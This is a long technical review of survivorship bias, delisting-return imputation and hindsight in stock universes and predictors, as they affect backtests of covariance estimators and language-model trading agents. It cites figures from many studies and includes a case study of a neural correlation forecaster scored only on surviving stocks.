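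Studies that impute a loss differ on its size and on which stocks should get it. *Re(Visiting) Time Series Foundation Models in Finance* (2025), which tests large pre-trained forecasting networks, assigns −30% to every missing delisting return, whatever the reason for the delisting. *The Price of Thought* (2026), which tests whether extra reasoning improves trading by language models, assigns −30% only when the CRSP code indicates poor performance and leaves other missing delisting returns blank. The narrower rule seems better in principle, since a missing return may belong to a merger, for which a 30% loss would be badly wrong.

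*Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) uses the harshest rule. It sets the month's return to −100% when CRSP marks the delisting return as missing or excludes it because the next available valuation came too long after the delisting. In the second case, the shares may well have been worth something. For example, a holder who received a payment two months after a liquidation is recorded as having lost everything.

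The convention makes little difference when few of the missing returns belong to failures. *The Logic of Factor Portfolios* (2026) uses monthly returns that already include most delisting losses, and it assigns the Treasury bill return to the 0.4% of monthly observations that have no return for the following month. Mergers account for 89% of these cases and performance-related delistings for 1%. The mergers have an average delisting return of 2.0%, so leaving out their gains lowers the average monthly return across all stocks by about 0.7 basis points. Leaving out the failures raises it by at most 0.4 basis points, even if every one was a total loss. These small effects are consistent with the paper's finding that using CRSP's delisting returns where available left its main results essentially unchanged. The effects could be larger in a portfolio concentrated in distressed companies.

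### Why a zero makes a dead stock look riskless

Zeros do more damage to a risk model than to an average return, because a stock that never moves has no measured risk. Suppose a stock's daily returns average about zero and have standard deviation $\sigma$. It trades for the first $m$ days of a test window of $T$ days, and the researcher fills the rest with zeros. The measured variance is then about

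$$\frac{m}{T}\,\sigma^2 .$$

If a stock with a daily standard deviation of 2% leaves after day 40 of a 100-day window and the remaining days are filled with zero returns, its measured standard deviation drops to 1.3%. If the stock actually lost 60% on day 41, including that loss raises the figure to 6.1%, so the zeros made one of the riskiest stocks in the window look like one of the safest.

They also change its correlations. Its covariance with a stock that keeps trading is multiplied by $m/T$, while its standard deviation is multiplied by $\sqrt{m/T}$. A correlation of $\rho$ therefore becomes about $\rho\sqrt{m/T}$, so 0.5 becomes 0.32 in this example.

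The effect carries over to portfolios. Suppose a basket of stocks has a daily standard deviation of 1%, and a second portfolio keeps fixed weights of 90% in that basket and 10% in a stock that loses 60% on the first day of a 100-day window and never trades again. If the delisted stock's returns are replaced with zeros, the second portfolio has a standard deviation of 0.90% and appears safer than the basket alone. With the loss included, its standard deviation is 1.08%.

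A network trained to minimise variance has the same problem. If its training data contain zero returns for delisted stocks, training rewards it for holding companies that are about to be delisted, and it may learn to favour whatever those companies have in common.

Ruelloux, Bongiorno and Challet (2026), in *Nonlinear Shrinkage for Higher Moments Estimation in Large Portfolios*, keep stocks in the test even if they leave the exchange. They count any daily return without valid closing prices at both ends as zero, and report how many such zeros they use. The paper extends shrinkage from correlations to fourth moments, which measure how much of a portfolio's risk comes from rare, extreme days. Each experiment draws stocks at random from past members of the Russell 1000, an index of large US companies, and scores the forecasts over the next 100 daily returns.

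With 50 stocks, a 100-day estimation window and 5,000 experiments, the test contains 25 million daily returns. Of these, 70,236 (0.28%) were missing, and 69,663 of the missing returns came after a delisted stock's last quote. If the delistings were spread evenly over the test windows, each would leave about 50 missing returns, which implies roughly 1,400 delistings among 250,000 stock selections. So although few returns were missing, perhaps one experiment in four contained a stock that was delisted during the window. One such stock alters 49 of the 1,225 correlations among 50 stocks.

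The rule also discards the first price change after a trading halt. If a company's shares stop trading for a week and reopen 40% lower, the test records a return of zero for the reopening and resumes with the next day's return. This must have been rare, since all but 573 of the missing returns followed a delisting.

Ruelloux and colleagues had little choice but to give delisted stocks a final return of zero, because their data provider supplied no verified settlement amounts. Zero is close to the true return for completed cash takeovers, but for failures it omits the extreme losses that fourth moments are meant to capture. The effect on their equal-weight portfolios is probably small. A 60% loss on one stock in 50 lowers the portfolio's value by 1.2%, about the size of an ordinary daily move. The missing loss could matter more in optimised portfolios, which can hold much more of a single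 stock.

### Settling the position

The most realistic approach is to simulate what happens in the investor's account. Bongiorno and Villassero do this in their test of a network that estimates covariances from incomplete price records. Their simulated brokerage account starts with $1 million and runs continuously from 2000 to 2025. In each session, the program applies splits and dividends, trades at the close, settles corporate actions, values the holdings and charges interest on any borrowing. In a cash takeover, the account receives cash for its shares. In a stock takeover, it receives the buyer's stock, with cash for any fraction of a share. The proceeds are then available for the next round of trading.

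Settlement requires the terms of every deal, and the researcher still has to choose a value for shares in a bankrupt company when no payment is recorded. The simulation measures only what the account earned, so it can't be used to evaluate a correlation forecast, which needs daily returns from both stocks in a pair. Once one of the companies no longer exists, there is no correct correlation to compare with the forecast.

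When a researcher has to impute a delisting loss, using a single figure can give the right average but understate risk. Suppose half of all failures lose 10% on delisting and the other half lose 50%. Assigning −30% to each gives the correct mean, but an average squared loss of 0.09 instead of 0.13. This matters little for return forecasts, but for variance forecasts it is safer to draw losses from the recorded delisting returns of similar companies or to repeat the test with several values. *Beyond Model Capacity* (2026) tests several values by inserting artificial delistings with losses of 30%, 60% and 100%.

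## How large has the distortion been, and do published tests guard against it?

Researchers have measured survivorship bias mainly in mutual funds, and most estimates are about 1% a year or less. *Toward Reliable Evaluation of LLM-Based Financial Multi-Agent Systems* (Nguyen and Pham, 2026) cites an estimate of 0.9% a year from Elton, Gruber and Blake, while *Survivorship Bias in Emerging Market Small-Cap Indices* (Ranse, 2025) attributes 1.4% to them. According to the 1997 draft of the fund study by Carhart and colleagues, Elton, Gruber and Blake's estimates ranged from zero to 2%, depending on how they adjusted returns for risk.

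The draft also cites other estimates. Grinblatt and Titman found a bias of 0.2% a year in returns before fees, which they calculated from the shares that funds held. Wermers later found the same. Brown and Goetzmann found 0.8% in a ten-year sample. Malkiel found 1.4% for funds that had survived ten years, and traced part of it to the funds' expenses. Shares charge no fees, so that part of the bias does not arise in tests of stock predictors.

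The overstatement also grows with the length of the sample. In Carhart's data it is 0.17% a year for one-year samples, 0.43% for five-year samples and about 1% for samples longer than fifteen years. A filter that requires survival through a one-year test window corresponds to the smallest figure, and a long backtest on funds that still exist today corresponds to the largest.

The annual error grows with the length of the sample because most funds close after several poor years rather than one. Suppose a fund closes whenever its combined return over two years is too low. Its first year counts toward one such test, and its second year counts toward two, once with the first year and once with the third. A bad second year is therefore more likely than a bad first year to close the fund, and longer samples contain more of these middle years. Carhart simulated 1,000 funds, of which 3.5% closed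 each year. When funds closed on their ten-year record, a 20-year sample of survivors overstated performance by about 0.67% a year. When a single bad year closed a fund, the annual error did not depend on the length of the sample.

### Picking today's index members

The errors are larger when researchers take their stocks from a current index list. Daniel and colleagues simulated buying equal amounts, in January 2001, of the 500 companies that would make up the S&P 500 at the end of 2006, and holding them. They then did the same with the index's January 2001 members, which an investor could have known at the time. The first portfolio returned 6.4% a year and the second 2.3%. The Sharpe ratio, a strategy's average return divided by its standard deviation (usually after subtracting the interest on cash), was 0.4 for the first and 0.1 for the second.

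In ten-year comparisons of the 500 largest US stocks, lists chosen with hindsight appeared less risky and showed higher returns. The largest estimated error in returns was about 8 percentage points a year. The difference in average returns between the two portfolios was not statistically significant in the first two decades, but it was in recent decades.

Only part of this distortion is survivorship bias in the strict sense. The rest comes from companies that joined the index as they grew or left it as they shrank, but kept trading. Daniel and colleagues do not separate these effects. Even a researcher whose database included every delisted stock would get most of the distortion by starting from the wrong list of index members.

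People did this because records of past index membership were hard to get. In 2008, according to Daniel and colleagues, Bloomberg, Reuters, Datastream and Yahoo Finance did not keep usable records, and Standard & Poor's supplied lists only from January 2000. Rebuilding the list for an arbitrary date required two academic databases that few practitioners had.

The habit persists in newer work. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, had language models trade 56 large US companies in replays of 2020, 2022 and 2026. Wang points out that these are today's large companies. Holding all 56 in equal amounts did far better in 2020 than SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500. The table compares these results with those of Daniel and colleagues and with Ranse's results for India.

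| Stocks and period | Chosen with hindsight | Comparison | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500, 2001–2006, per year | 6.4% | 2.3% | 4.1 |
| Dow Jones, 2001–2007, per year | 3.8% | 3.2% | 0.6 |
| Dow Jones, 1973–2007, per year | 7.8% | 5.7% | 2.1 |
| Indian small companies, 2016–2025, per year | 26.2% | 21.2% | 4.9 |
| 56 US large companies, 2020 | +40.1% | +17.2% | 22.9 |
| 56 US large companies, 2022 | −12.4% | −18.6% | 6.2 |
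| 56 US large companies, 2026 to 11 November | +11.4% | +12.1% | −0.7 |

In Wang's data, the gap between the portfolio and SPY shrinks as the test period approaches the date of the list and is gone by 2026, as we would expect if hindsight caused it. But there are only three periods, and some of each gap comes from weighting rather than the choice of companies, because SPY gives the largest companies the most weight while Wang's portfolio weights all 56 equally.

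### Is the Indian comparison a fair one?

Ranse's Indian figures look like the most direct measurement of the distortion for stocks. One portfolio holds the 252 current members of the NIFTY Smallcap 250, an index of smaller Indian companies, from September 2016 to September 2025. The other draws on the 1,437 stocks that Ranse identifies as members at any time in that period. Both weight their stocks equally and rebalance daily. The first has a Sharpe ratio of 1.160 and the second 1.063.

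The larger set is not a point-in-time universe either. Ranse says the second portfolio held between 252 and about 600 stocks on a given day, but the index has only about 250 members, so on many days the portfolio must have held stocks that had already left the index or had not yet joined it. Holding a stock because it will join later relies on future information, just as using today's list does. The true members at each date might have earned more or less than 21.2%, because companies join a small-company index both by growing and by shrinking, and their earlier returns could raise or lower the average.

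Ranse may also have misidentified some of the 1,437. The exchange publishes no past membership lists, so at each quarter-end Ranse ranked all shares by the value traded that day, as a stand-in for company size, and took places 151 to 400. Ranse reports a perfect match with the 252 current members, which is impossible because the method picks only 250 stocks. A spot check of the method counts the ticker SETFNIFBK as a correctly identified former member, but it belongs to an exchange-traded fund that tracks Indian bank shares. The method also follows tickers rather than companies, so it treats a renamed company as dead. Ranse's ten worst "dead" stocks include Crompton Greaves, which had renamed itself CG Power and was still trading.

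By Ranse's count, only 232 of the 1,185 stocks that left the index stopped trading. The rest had become too large or too small for it. Most of the difference between the two portfolios therefore comes from index membership. Ranse's test of delisting returns supports this. The main estimate uses each stock's last traded price and gives a gap of 4.9 points. Assuming that delisted stocks had a final loss of 50%, 75% or 100% raises the gap to 5.2, 5.8 or 6.5 points.

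The sign of the distortion also depends on how stocks are weighted. When Ranse weights stocks by the value traded and caps extreme daily returns, the current members earn 6.2% a year and the larger set 8.3%. With equal weights and the same cap, the current members still lead by 4.8 points. Ranse attributes the reversal to companies that outgrew the index, which had done very well and carry a lot of weight in the larger set. Daniel and colleagues cite some supporting evidence from the United States, a study by Cai and Houge of the Russell 2000, an index of small companies, from 1979 to 2004. Buying the members and never updating the list beat the annually updated index by 2.2% over one year and 17.3% over five. The stocks that left kept rising, and newly listed companies that joined did poorly.

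Picking today's members probably inflates returns in India, since the equal-weight gap was positive in eight of the ten calendar years. The 4.9 points is best read as a rough indication of the size of the effect, not as an estimate of survivorship bias.

### When hindsight lowers a result

A biased list can also make a strategy look worse than it was. Valeyre (2019), in *Modélisation fine de la matrice de covariance/corrélation des actions*, a doctoral thesis written at an asset manager, used 611 US stocks selected in 2013. Valeyre estimates that survivor bias over 2000–2013 added 1 to the Sharpe ratio of the size factor, which buys small companies and shorts large ones, and subtracted 0.2 from the Sharpe ratio of momentum, which buys recent winners and shorts recent losers. For comparison, the whole US market had a Sharpe ratio of 0.43 from 1925 to 2021, according to Azevedo, Hoegner and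 Velikov in *The Expected Returns on Machine-Learning Strategies*.

The likely reason is that a company that was small in 2000 and still made a selection in 2013 had usually grown in between, which inflates the measured return from buying small companies. Momentum earns part of its profit by shorting losers that later collapse, and the list omits those companies.

Survivorship also distorts comparisons between funds. Carhart found that a sample limited to funds alive at the end of the period makes funds with high expenses and high turnover look better, relative to other funds, than they were, and makes large funds look worse. If the researcher instead requires funds to survive a long time after the ranking date, the errors in how performance relates to size and to sales charges reverse direction.

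Selecting stocks using only past data, a common defence, can still leave survivorship bias if the candidates come from a current list. Gencay (2026), in *What survives honest evaluation?*, tests trading strategies that language models devise and finds no convincing evidence for any of them. Every 21 trading days, the program picks the 200 most heavily traded of 453 large US companies, using only past trading data. But the 453 come from a current list, and only eight of them leave the exchange between 2015 and 2026. At the historical rate of about 8% a year, roughly 60% of a typical set of US shares would have disappeared over eleven years. Large companies last longer, but eight is still very few.

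Gencay discloses this and argues that it makes the negative result conservative, because a list of survivors makes active strategies look better. That is reasonable for a strategy that only buys shares, but less safe for one that also shorts them, since leaving out failed companies removes profits from the short side, as in Valeyre's data. The list also makes the buy-and-hold portfolio that Gencay uses for comparison look better. The bias probably doesn't change the negative result here. Momentum had a Sharpe ratio of −0.07 in 2017–2021 and 0.01 in 2022–2025, and adding 0.2 to either would still leave it far below what Gencay's tests require.

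### Choosing the predictors in hindsight

A test with a stock universe free of survivorship bias can still rely on hindsight in choosing the model's inputs. Many studies use predictors from published academic research and simulate trades from years before that research appeared. A simulated trade in 1990 can therefore draw on a 2020 researcher's knowledge of which of the thousands of possible accounting ratios predicted returns in the 1990s.

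Li, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning from a "Universe" of signals*, measured how much this might matter. They applied 76 standard transformations to each of 240 accounting variables and kept the 18,113 signals that made sense. They trained boosted regression trees, a model that adds up many small decision trees, and simulated a portfolio from 1987 to 2019 that bought the tenth of US stocks with the highest forecasts and shorted the tenth with the lowest. They compared the results with those of an influential 2020 study by Gu, Kelly and Xiu, who trained the same kind of model on a curated set of predictors. They also tried a much simpler rule that ranks the 18,113 signals by past performance and trades on the best and worst.

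| Inputs and method | Sharpe ratio, equal-weighted | Sharpe ratio, weighted by company size |
|---|---|---|
| Curated predictors, boosted trees (Gu, Kelly and Xiu) | 1.73 | 0.81 |
| 18,113 mechanical signals, boosted trees | 1.02 | 0.30 |
| 18,113 mechanical signals, ranked by past performance | 1.60 | 1.17 |

The trees' Sharpe ratio falls by 41% in equal-weighted portfolios and 63% in size-weighted ones. To check that their code wasn't at fault, Li and colleagues ran it on published predictors and obtained equal-weighted Sharpe ratios between 2.21 and 3.64.

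Hindsight does not explain the whole loss. The ranking rule used only information that investors had at the time, yet it nearly matched the curated predictors in equal-weighted portfolios and beat them in size-weighted ones. So part of the trees' problem was that they could not find the useful signals among 18,113, and Li and colleagues stress the value of choosing inputs well. The two studies also cover slightly different years, and Li and colleagues rebalance once a year, which gives up any profit from faster trading.

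Azevedo and colleagues have a cleaner design because they keep the same models and change one thing at a time. They test nine models from 2000 onward, using up to 320 published predictors. When each year's model can use only predictors that academics had already published, the average Sharpe ratio falls by about 26%. Including trading costs lowers it by about 15%, and dropping the years before 2005 lowers it by about 11%. All the changes together reduce it by about 57%, though the loss ranges from 23% for the best model to 92% for the worst.

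The publication rule lowers returns by 46 basis points a month, or about 5.5 percentage points a year. That is similar to the gap from using today's index members in India or the S&P 500, and several times the survivorship bias in funds. The estimate combines look-ahead bias with a real decline in some predictors, which stop working after publication when investors start trading on them. The reduction would have been smaller for an investor who had found the same signals before publication.

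### What tests of language-model traders report

Testing a trading program built on a language model involves all of these choices at once, and two reviews from November 2026 examine how studies document them. Xu and colleagues chose 18 studies from 2022 to 2026, and in 14 of them the choice of assets affects what the results mean.

Under the standard set out by Xu and colleagues, a study that makes claims about a broad market must state its selection rule, the date of the information behind it, and how it dealt with past membership and with stocks that left. A study of a few assets can meet the standard by fixing them before the test window starts and limiting its claims to them. None of the 14 studies met the standard. Eleven gave a partial account, and three (TradingAgents, FLAG-Trader and FinVision) gave none. Xu and colleagues found no study that rebuilt historical membership or described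 how it handled exits. The ATLAS paper states that its system makes no adjustment for survivorship.

Giving a partial account does not partly protect a study from bias. FinCon is among the eleven because it published its rule, but that rule requires at least 800 articles and counts news from the test period. Xu and colleagues say that their labels describe reporting and do not measure bias. They also picked the 18 studies by judgement, so the counts don't give a rate for the whole field.

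Zhang's *Short Windows, Unmodelled Costs, Unknown Cutoffs* (2026) is broader but less detailed on this point. Of the 91 papers it reviews, 75 contain a trading test. Of those 75, 38 deduct no trading costs and only seven estimate costs from data. The median test window is 12 months, and 18 papers test on six months or less. Of the 54 papers that state how many assets they used, 20 used ten or fewer.

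Zhang used language models to code the papers on a form with ten fields fixed in advance. None of the fields covers how researchers chose their stocks or whether they included delisted ones. Zhang's proposed minimum for future papers includes the number of assets but not the rule or date of their selection. So this larger review has no count of studies with a point-in-time universe. The closest substitute is a table in which Nguyen and Pham score eight trading systems on five criteria, including a point-in-time universe. No system meets more than two of the criteria.

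Zhang's counts suggest that survivorship in the strict sense hardly matters in a six-month test of ten stocks. At a departure rate of 8% a year, such a test would lose 0.4 of a stock on average, and less if the companies are large. The choice of the ten stocks may matter a great deal. TradingAgents, for example, reports Sharpe ratios of 5.60 to 8.21 on Apple, Alphabet and Amazon from January to March 2024. None of the three was going to be delisted in those months, but the paper appeared in December 2024, when their results for the period were common knowledge. A list of three famous winners is misleading even without delistings. Nguyen and Pham attribute those ratios to the short, rising market, a further problem that a better stock list would not fix.

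### What FINSABER changed

*Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (2025) introduced FINSABER, a framework for testing language-model traders on data from 2000 to 2024. In each test window, strategies that select stocks start from a list that was accurate at the time, such as the S&P 500's members on that date, including companies that later left the exchange. Xu and colleagues looked for this safeguard in the 14 studies they examined and did not find it.

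According to Zhang, the tested systems' reported advantage largely disappears over two decades and more than a hundred stocks. The best-known example is FinMem, a language-model trader with a layered memory, whose gain of 23.26% on Microsoft shares became a loss of 22.04%. FINSABER changed several things together, so these results do not measure survivorship bias alone. The table shows which of the changes could have affected FinMem's result.

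| What FINSABER changed | Error it addresses | Could it explain the Microsoft result? |
|---|---|---|
| Historical index lists with delisted companies | Survivorship and index hindsight | No, since Microsoft stayed listed |
| Two decades and over a hundred stocks | Too few stocks and market conditions | No, since this is one stock in one short period |
| Different test dates | Window choice | Yes |
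| Trading costs | Missing costs | Yes |

Nguyen and Pham attribute the reversal to a slightly different window, eight months instead of six, and to the inclusion of costs. A rough calculation suggests that the window explains much of it. They put the cost of buying and selling a share at 10 to 20 basis points. Even a program that bought and sold its whole position on each of the roughly 170 trading days in eight months would lose at most about 34 points to costs, compared with a swing of 45. Randomness in the model's answers also adds some noise. In Wang's tests, two runs of the same model that differed only in random seed ended 5.2 points apart on average.

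Costs can matter a lot in other cases. Xu and colleagues cite a rerun of TradingAgents on five stocks over one year, in which the Sharpe ratio was 0.43 before costs and 0.22 after them. Both calculations used the same stocks, so survivorship bias does not explain the drop.

Isolating the effect of the stock list would require running the same strategies twice, on the same dates and with the same costs, once with historical members and once with today's. The decline over FINSABER's full history doesn't come from such a comparison. Its historical lists are still useful because they prevent an error that, based on evidence from the S&P 500, can reach several percentage points a year.

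### Checks that miss the problem, and one that finds it

A strong statistical result does not protect against these biases. Gencay uses the deflated Sharpe ratio, which tests whether a strategy performed better than the best result expected by luck, given the number of strategies tried. To check the method, Gencay planted a strategy that could see the next day's return. It had a Sharpe ratio of 34.7 in the design period and 51.5 in the later evaluation period, and passed the deflated test with the highest possible score. The test corrects for luck in trying many strategies, but it is valid only if the returns are free of hindsight. A stock list chosen with hindsight produces a much weaker signal than the next day's prices, but it biases the returns in the same way, and the test cannot detect it.

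Comparing a strategy with random picks from the same list of stocks works better. Daniel and colleagues proposed this in 2008 to account for biases that a researcher can't identify. If the list inflates the strategy's returns, it inflates the random picks' returns too.

In Wang's test, the stocks that the language models bought were ahead of SPY by an average of 1.01% after twenty trading days, and the stocks they sold were ahead by 0.94%. The gain on the bought stocks is therefore weak evidence of skill. Wang also replaced each traded stock with a random one from the same industry on the same day, repeated this 1,000 times, and ranked the models' five-day results among the random ones. The average run ranked at the 54th percentile, compared with the 50th for a trader with no skill.

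## What happens when learned correlation estimators are tested only on survivors?

A survivor filter can distort a test even when the test does not involve trading profits. Manolakis and colleagues train a neural network to forecast next year's correlations between two groups of US stocks, but they score it only on stocks that stay listed throughout that year. The rest of their design is careful, so the filter's effect is easier to isolate.

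### The task and the network

Suppose a researcher draws 1,000 stocks and puts 250 in the first group and 750 in the second. The table of correlations between the groups has 187,500 entries. An investor needs this table to copy a portfolio of second-group stocks while holding only first-group stocks. The network receives the correlations from 500 trading days and forecasts the table for the next 240.

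The network doesn't forecast the entries one by one. It starts from a singular value decomposition, which rewrites the table of past correlations as a sum:

$$\hat C = \sum_{k=1}^{250} \hat s_k\, \hat u_k \hat v_k^\top .$$

Here $\hat u_k$ holds the weights of a portfolio of first-group stocks and $\hat v_k$ the weights of a portfolio of second-group stocks. The singular value $\hat s_k$ measures how strongly the two portfolios moved together. The network leaves the portfolio weights unchanged and replaces each $\hat s_k$ with $\hat s_k + \delta_k$, so it computes 250 corrections instead of 187,500 correlations.

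For each $k$, the network's inputs are the singular value, the variances of the two portfolios, and the number of stocks in each group divided by the number of days. One layer reads the sequence of inputs in both directions, so each correction can depend on all the singular values. The network has 331,355 parameters regardless of the number of stocks. Manolakis and colleagues train it on sets of 50 to 500 stocks and test it on up to 1,000.

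The walk-forward test covers 2017 to 2024, with a newly trained network and 1,000 forecasts for each year. The score is the average squared error over all the entries in the table:

$$\text{MSE} = \frac{1}{n_x n_y}\sum_{i,j}\bigl(\tilde C_{ij}-C^{\text{test}}_{ij}\bigr)^2 ,$$

where $n_x$ and $n_y$ are the sizes of the two groups, $\tilde C_{ij}$ is the forecast and $C^{\text{test}}_{ij}$ is the correlation that actually followed. A forecast of 0.5 for a pair whose correlation turns out to be 0.3 contributes 0.04 to the sum.

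### The filter

In their main text, Manolakis and colleagues write that they rebuild the list of eligible stocks for each window using only information from before the evaluation date. But in an appendix, they disclose that the correlation experiment excludes every stock that will be delisted within the next 240 trading days, so it includes only stocks that survive the full horizon. Someone who read only the main text would reasonably assume that this experiment also used a point-in-time universe.

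The stock count doesn't show the filter's effect, because Manolakis and colleagues apply the filter before they pick the 1,000 largest companies, and the next-largest survivor replaces each company it removes. They do not report how many it removes. If US stocks left the exchange at about 8% a year, a 240-day window would lose about 75 stocks in 1,000, and one in seven pairs between the groups would include a stock that left. The true figures are probably lower, because large companies last longer.

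Manolakis and colleagues call the effect mild but don't measure it. They justify the filter by saying that it avoids missing data and that they aim to compare estimators rather than simulate a complete trading strategy.

The second reason has some merit. Every estimator is tested on the same stocks and dates, so a filter that makes the task easier for all of them by the same amount doesn't change their ranking. The experiment's conclusions also don't concern returns, so they avoid the inflated profits that survivor lists can produce. But the missing stocks might not affect every estimator equally, because the network also learned its corrections from survivors, while the other estimators are mostly formulas that use only the estimation window.

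The appendix also lists three remedies. One is a shorter test window, which the paper uses in a separate ten-day portfolio experiment. The others are computing correlations on overlapping dates and checking how the results change as the filter is relaxed.

### The scores

The simplest alternative is the sample estimate, which uses the correlations of the last 500 days as the forecast. The analytical cleaner is a formula by Benaych-Georges, Bouchaud and Potters for correcting the singular values. It is optimal for very large tables if correlations are stable and no single factor dominates them. The cross-validated cleaner allows for a dominant factor. It finds the portfolios using some of the 500 days and measures how strongly they move together on the remaining days.

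These are the errors with a quarter of the stocks in the first group:

| Estimator | 250 stocks | 500 stocks | 1,000 stocks | 1,000 stocks, shuffled dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 0.0295 | 0.0277 | 0.0296 | 0.0107 |
| Cross-validated cleaner | 0.0330 | 0.0328 | 0.0328 | 0.0106 |
| Sample estimate | 0.0342 | 0.0340 | 0.0340 | 0.0112 |
| Analytical cleaner | 0.0303 | 0.0317 | 0.0656 | 0.0684 |

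With 1,000 stocks, the network's squared error is 13% lower than the sample estimate's and 10% lower than the cross-validated cleaner's. The gain on a typical pair is small, since the square root of the error is 0.172 for the network and 0.184 for the sample estimate. Both usually miss the correlation by a fair amount. With 250 stocks, the difference between the network and the analytical cleaner is not statistically significant.

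The analytical cleaner gets much worse as the number of stocks grows. Manolakis and colleagues attribute this to the market factor, the tendency of most stocks to rise and fall together. If every pair among $n$ stocks has correlation $m$, the largest eigenvalue of their correlation matrix is

$$1 + m(n-1).$$

With $m = 0.3$, this is about 76 for 250 stocks and 301 for 1,000. The derivation of the analytical cleaner assumes that the largest eigenvalue stays bounded as the number of stocks grows, and a market factor violates that assumption.

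To check this explanation, Manolakis and colleagues subtracted each day's average return across all stocks, which removes most of the market factor. In the test with 1,000 stocks and shuffled dates, the analytical cleaner's error fell from about 0.068 to about 0.010.

The filter leaves out pairs that may be unusually hard to forecast. In the earlier example of a cash bid, the target's correlation with the market fell from 0.5 to about 0.22. If its correlation with another stock fell in proportion, from 0.35 to about 0.15, a forecast of 0.35 would have a squared error of about 0.04. Even before sampling noise, that is larger than the sample estimate's average error in the table. The errors in the table are therefore probably too low for all the stocks an investor could have held.

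### The shuffled-date control

The last column of the table comes from a control experiment. Manolakis and colleagues combine the 500 estimation days with the 240 test days, shuffle them, and split them again into windows of 500 and 240 days. Each window then mixes earlier and later days, so the true correlations are the same on average in both, and any difference between the windows is sampling noise.

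On shuffled dates, the sample estimate's error is 0.0112, about a third of its error on dates in their normal order. The other two thirds must come mainly from real changes in correlations between periods. The network also loses its lead over the cross-validated cleaner on shuffled dates, where there is only noise to remove. This suggests that the lead comes from learning how correlations tend to change.

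Shuffling cannot reveal survivorship bias because it changes only the order of the days, not the list of stocks. A company that went bankrupt in month five is missing from the 740 days whatever their order. The control also needs stocks with nearly complete records. If the researcher kept a company that stopped trading in month five, shuffling would scatter its blank days across both windows, and it would look like a stock that traded irregularly throughout.

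The filter may also make changes in correlations look smaller than they are. Stocks that receive takeover bids or fail are probably among those whose correlations change most, and most of them are missing from both the ordinary and the shuffled tests. The estimate that two thirds of the error comes from changing correlations applies to surviving stocks, and the share for all stocks could well be higher.

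### What other covariance studies do

Covariance studies commonly exclude stocks that leave during the test window, though their windows are usually much shorter. *Covariance Matrix Estimation under Total Positivity for Portfolio Selection* (2019) tests portfolios of 100 to 500 US stocks over 360 periods of 21 trading days, from 1986 to 2015. It requires each stock to have complete returns for the coming 21 days. *Regularizing stock return covariance matrices via multiple testing of correlations* (2024) adopts the same rule from earlier work for portfolios of 25 to 500 stocks.

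Bongiorno and Challet (2023), in *Covariance Matrix Filtering and Portfolio Optimisation*, argue that researchers should choose stocks using only information available at the start of the investment period, and warn that companies that are large at a given date have usually done well beforehand. They still require every stock to stay listed through the test window of 5 or 20 days, which they say involves "a limited amount of foresightedness". When a stock drops out of the 500 largest companies during one of their simulations, they sell it and buy a random replacement.

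In *Filtering time-dependent covariance matrices using time-independent eigenvalues* (2023), by contrast, Bongiorno, Challet and Loeper drop stocks with 20% or more zero or missing returns in the estimation window but leave the test window unfiltered to avoid using future information. Their test windows range from 40 to 500 days, so leaving them unfiltered matters more than it would over a one-month window.

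This removes one source of bias but may leave another. Bongiorno, Challet and Loeper use about 25 years of data on about 1,000 US stocks but do not explain in their data appendix how they chose the stocks. A fixed list of 1,000 could favour survivors, since about 4,000 companies passed through the daily list of the 1,000 largest that Bongiorno and colleagues used. The appendix also gives no rule for scoring a stock after it leaves the exchange, and the earlier examples with zeros showed that the choice of rule can change the measured risk considerably.

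In their study of neural minimum-variance portfolios, Bongiorno and colleagues criticise earlier machine-learning studies for testing only on stocks that survived. For example, one study used 128 firms that survived from 2012 to 2023, and another used 20 surviving members of the S&P 500. They list this among the problems that keep such models out of practical use. Their own study excludes stocks that will be delisted within five trading days. The same three researchers wrote the cross-correlation study, which excludes stocks that will be delisted within 240 trading days.

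They also warn that when every stock is kept, a company about to complete a merger can make a minimum-variance portfolio look safe even though the portfolio earns little. They therefore recommend checking the Sharpe ratio as well as the volatility.

*High-dimensional covariance matrix estimators on simulated portfolios with complex structures* (2024) uses 441 S&P 500 stocks, each with a return for all 2,515 trading days from January 2012 to December 2021. The estimation windows are 882 days long, so the first forecast dates from mid-2015. A stock was included in that forecast only if it kept trading for another six and a half years.

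A study can guard against leakage in training and still use future information to choose its stocks. Ranco (2026), in *Do Econophysics-Inspired Inputs Improve Neural Covariance Forecasting?*, tests whether tools from physics help a network forecast the next day's covariance matrix. To check for leakage, Ranco replaced all the data from the first test day onward with absurd values and confirmed that the trained network did not change. However, the 29 stocks in the study were chosen because they belonged to the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, at some point between December 2012 and February 2015, so a company could qualify by joining the index after the data began. Ranco's check cannot detect this problem because it covers only training, and the stocks were chosen before that.

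The damage in Ranco's case is probably small. The forecasts are for only one day ahead, so few if any stocks could leave before their forecast was scored. The main finding is also negative, in that the physics-inspired inputs made no detectable difference and the network did not significantly beat a simple regression on past volatility.

The table shows how far each rule looks ahead:

| Study | Test window | Condition on the future |
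|---|---|---|
| Ranco | 1 day | Index membership at some point in the sample |
| Bongiorno and colleagues | 5 days | No delisting in the window |
| Bongiorno and Villassero | 5 days | None |
| Bongiorno and Challet | 5 or 20 days | Listed throughout the window |
| *Covariance Matrix Estimation under Total Positivity for Portfolio Selection* | 21 days | Complete returns in the window |
| *Regularizing stock return covariance matrices via multiple testing of correlations* | 21 days | Complete returns in the window |
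| Bongiorno, Challet and Loeper | 40 to 500 days | None in the test window |
| Manolakis and colleagues | 240 days | No delisting in the window |
| *High-dimensional covariance matrix estimators on simulated portfolios with complex structures* | Windows within a ten-year panel | Complete returns until the end of 2021 |

### Which results depend on the filter

The analytical cleaner's failure on large sets of stocks almost certainly doesn't depend on the filter, because the market factor explains it and Manolakis and colleagues reproduced it in simulations, where no stock can be delisted. With 550 simulated stocks and a strong common factor, the analytical cleaner's error was 0.0793, compared with about 0.0008 for both the network and the cross-validated cleaner.

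The simulations also support the claim that the network can learn from changing correlations. The network had the lowest error in all three simulated markets with several common factors whose volatilities and correlations vary over time. With three factors, its error was 0.0023, against 0.0029 for the cross-validated cleaner. These results show that the method can work without a survivor filter, but each simulated market had its own separately trained network, and real takeovers and bankruptcies do not follow the simulation's rules.

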